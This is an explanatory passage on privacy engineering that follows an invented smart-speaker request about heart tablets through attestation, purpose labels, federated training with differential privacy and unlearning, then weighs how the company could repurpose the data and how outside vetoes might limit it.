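In an invented example, a European company that makes speakers uses all these methods. A woman asks one of its speakers to remind her at eight each morning to take her heart tablets. The company has told her that it will use the request to provide reminders and, with her consent, to improve speech recognition.

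The speaker detects the wake word on the device but can't interpret the whole sentence, so it checks a cloud server's attestation, encrypts the recording and sends it. The server works out the time and text of the reminder, returns them and deletes the recording. The user's account stores the reminder with a label that allows use for service but prohibits marketing. When an analyst searches the database for customers with heart conditions and gives marketing as the purpose, it returns nothing.

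The smart speaker also keeps a copy of the recording for a few days. Overnight, it trains the speech recogniser on that copy and sends the company masked updates to the model. The company adds noise so that the finished model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 for each household. If the user closes her account, the company retrains the part of the model that was trained on her data.

At every stage the company could change the purpose without breaking any of the technology.

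| Stage | How the company could change the purpose | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| In the speaker | Update the software so that it sends more sound, or new facts drawn from it | A rise in traffic, if the additions are large |
| On the secure server | Approve a new program that keeps a transcript | The change, if someone reads the published code |
| In the database | Add marketing to the allowed purposes, or remove the label | Nothing |
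| In training | Have speakers train a model that detects illness from the voice, or raise ε | Very little, because the masked changes look the same |
| After she leaves | Stop retraining, or declare the model anonymous | Nothing without the company's records |

The company could change the permitted purpose most easily in the database, where an employee with the right authority could edit one line of a configuration file. The labels would then carry the new purpose to every copy of the reminder a woman gave her smart speaker. The change would be hardest to make on the secure server, because the company would have to publish the program that made it. But the woman's speaker would automatically accept the new program, as it does any program the company has approved.

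Each of these changes could still be unlawful, even though the software would not prevent it. Using data about her heart tablets for marketing would require a new legal basis and, because the data concern health, probably her explicit consent.

A company could limit its own use of data by giving someone else a veto over changes. The speaker might reject a server program unless an independent body had also signed it, or refuse a new training task until the owner agreed. The company could also send every change to its list of allowed purposes to a regulator. The main drawback would be delay. Security repairs go through the same update system, so a speaker stays open to attack while it waits for a second signature or for an owner who never reads notifications. Someone would therefore have to read the code as part of the outside check to distinguish repairs from new purposes.
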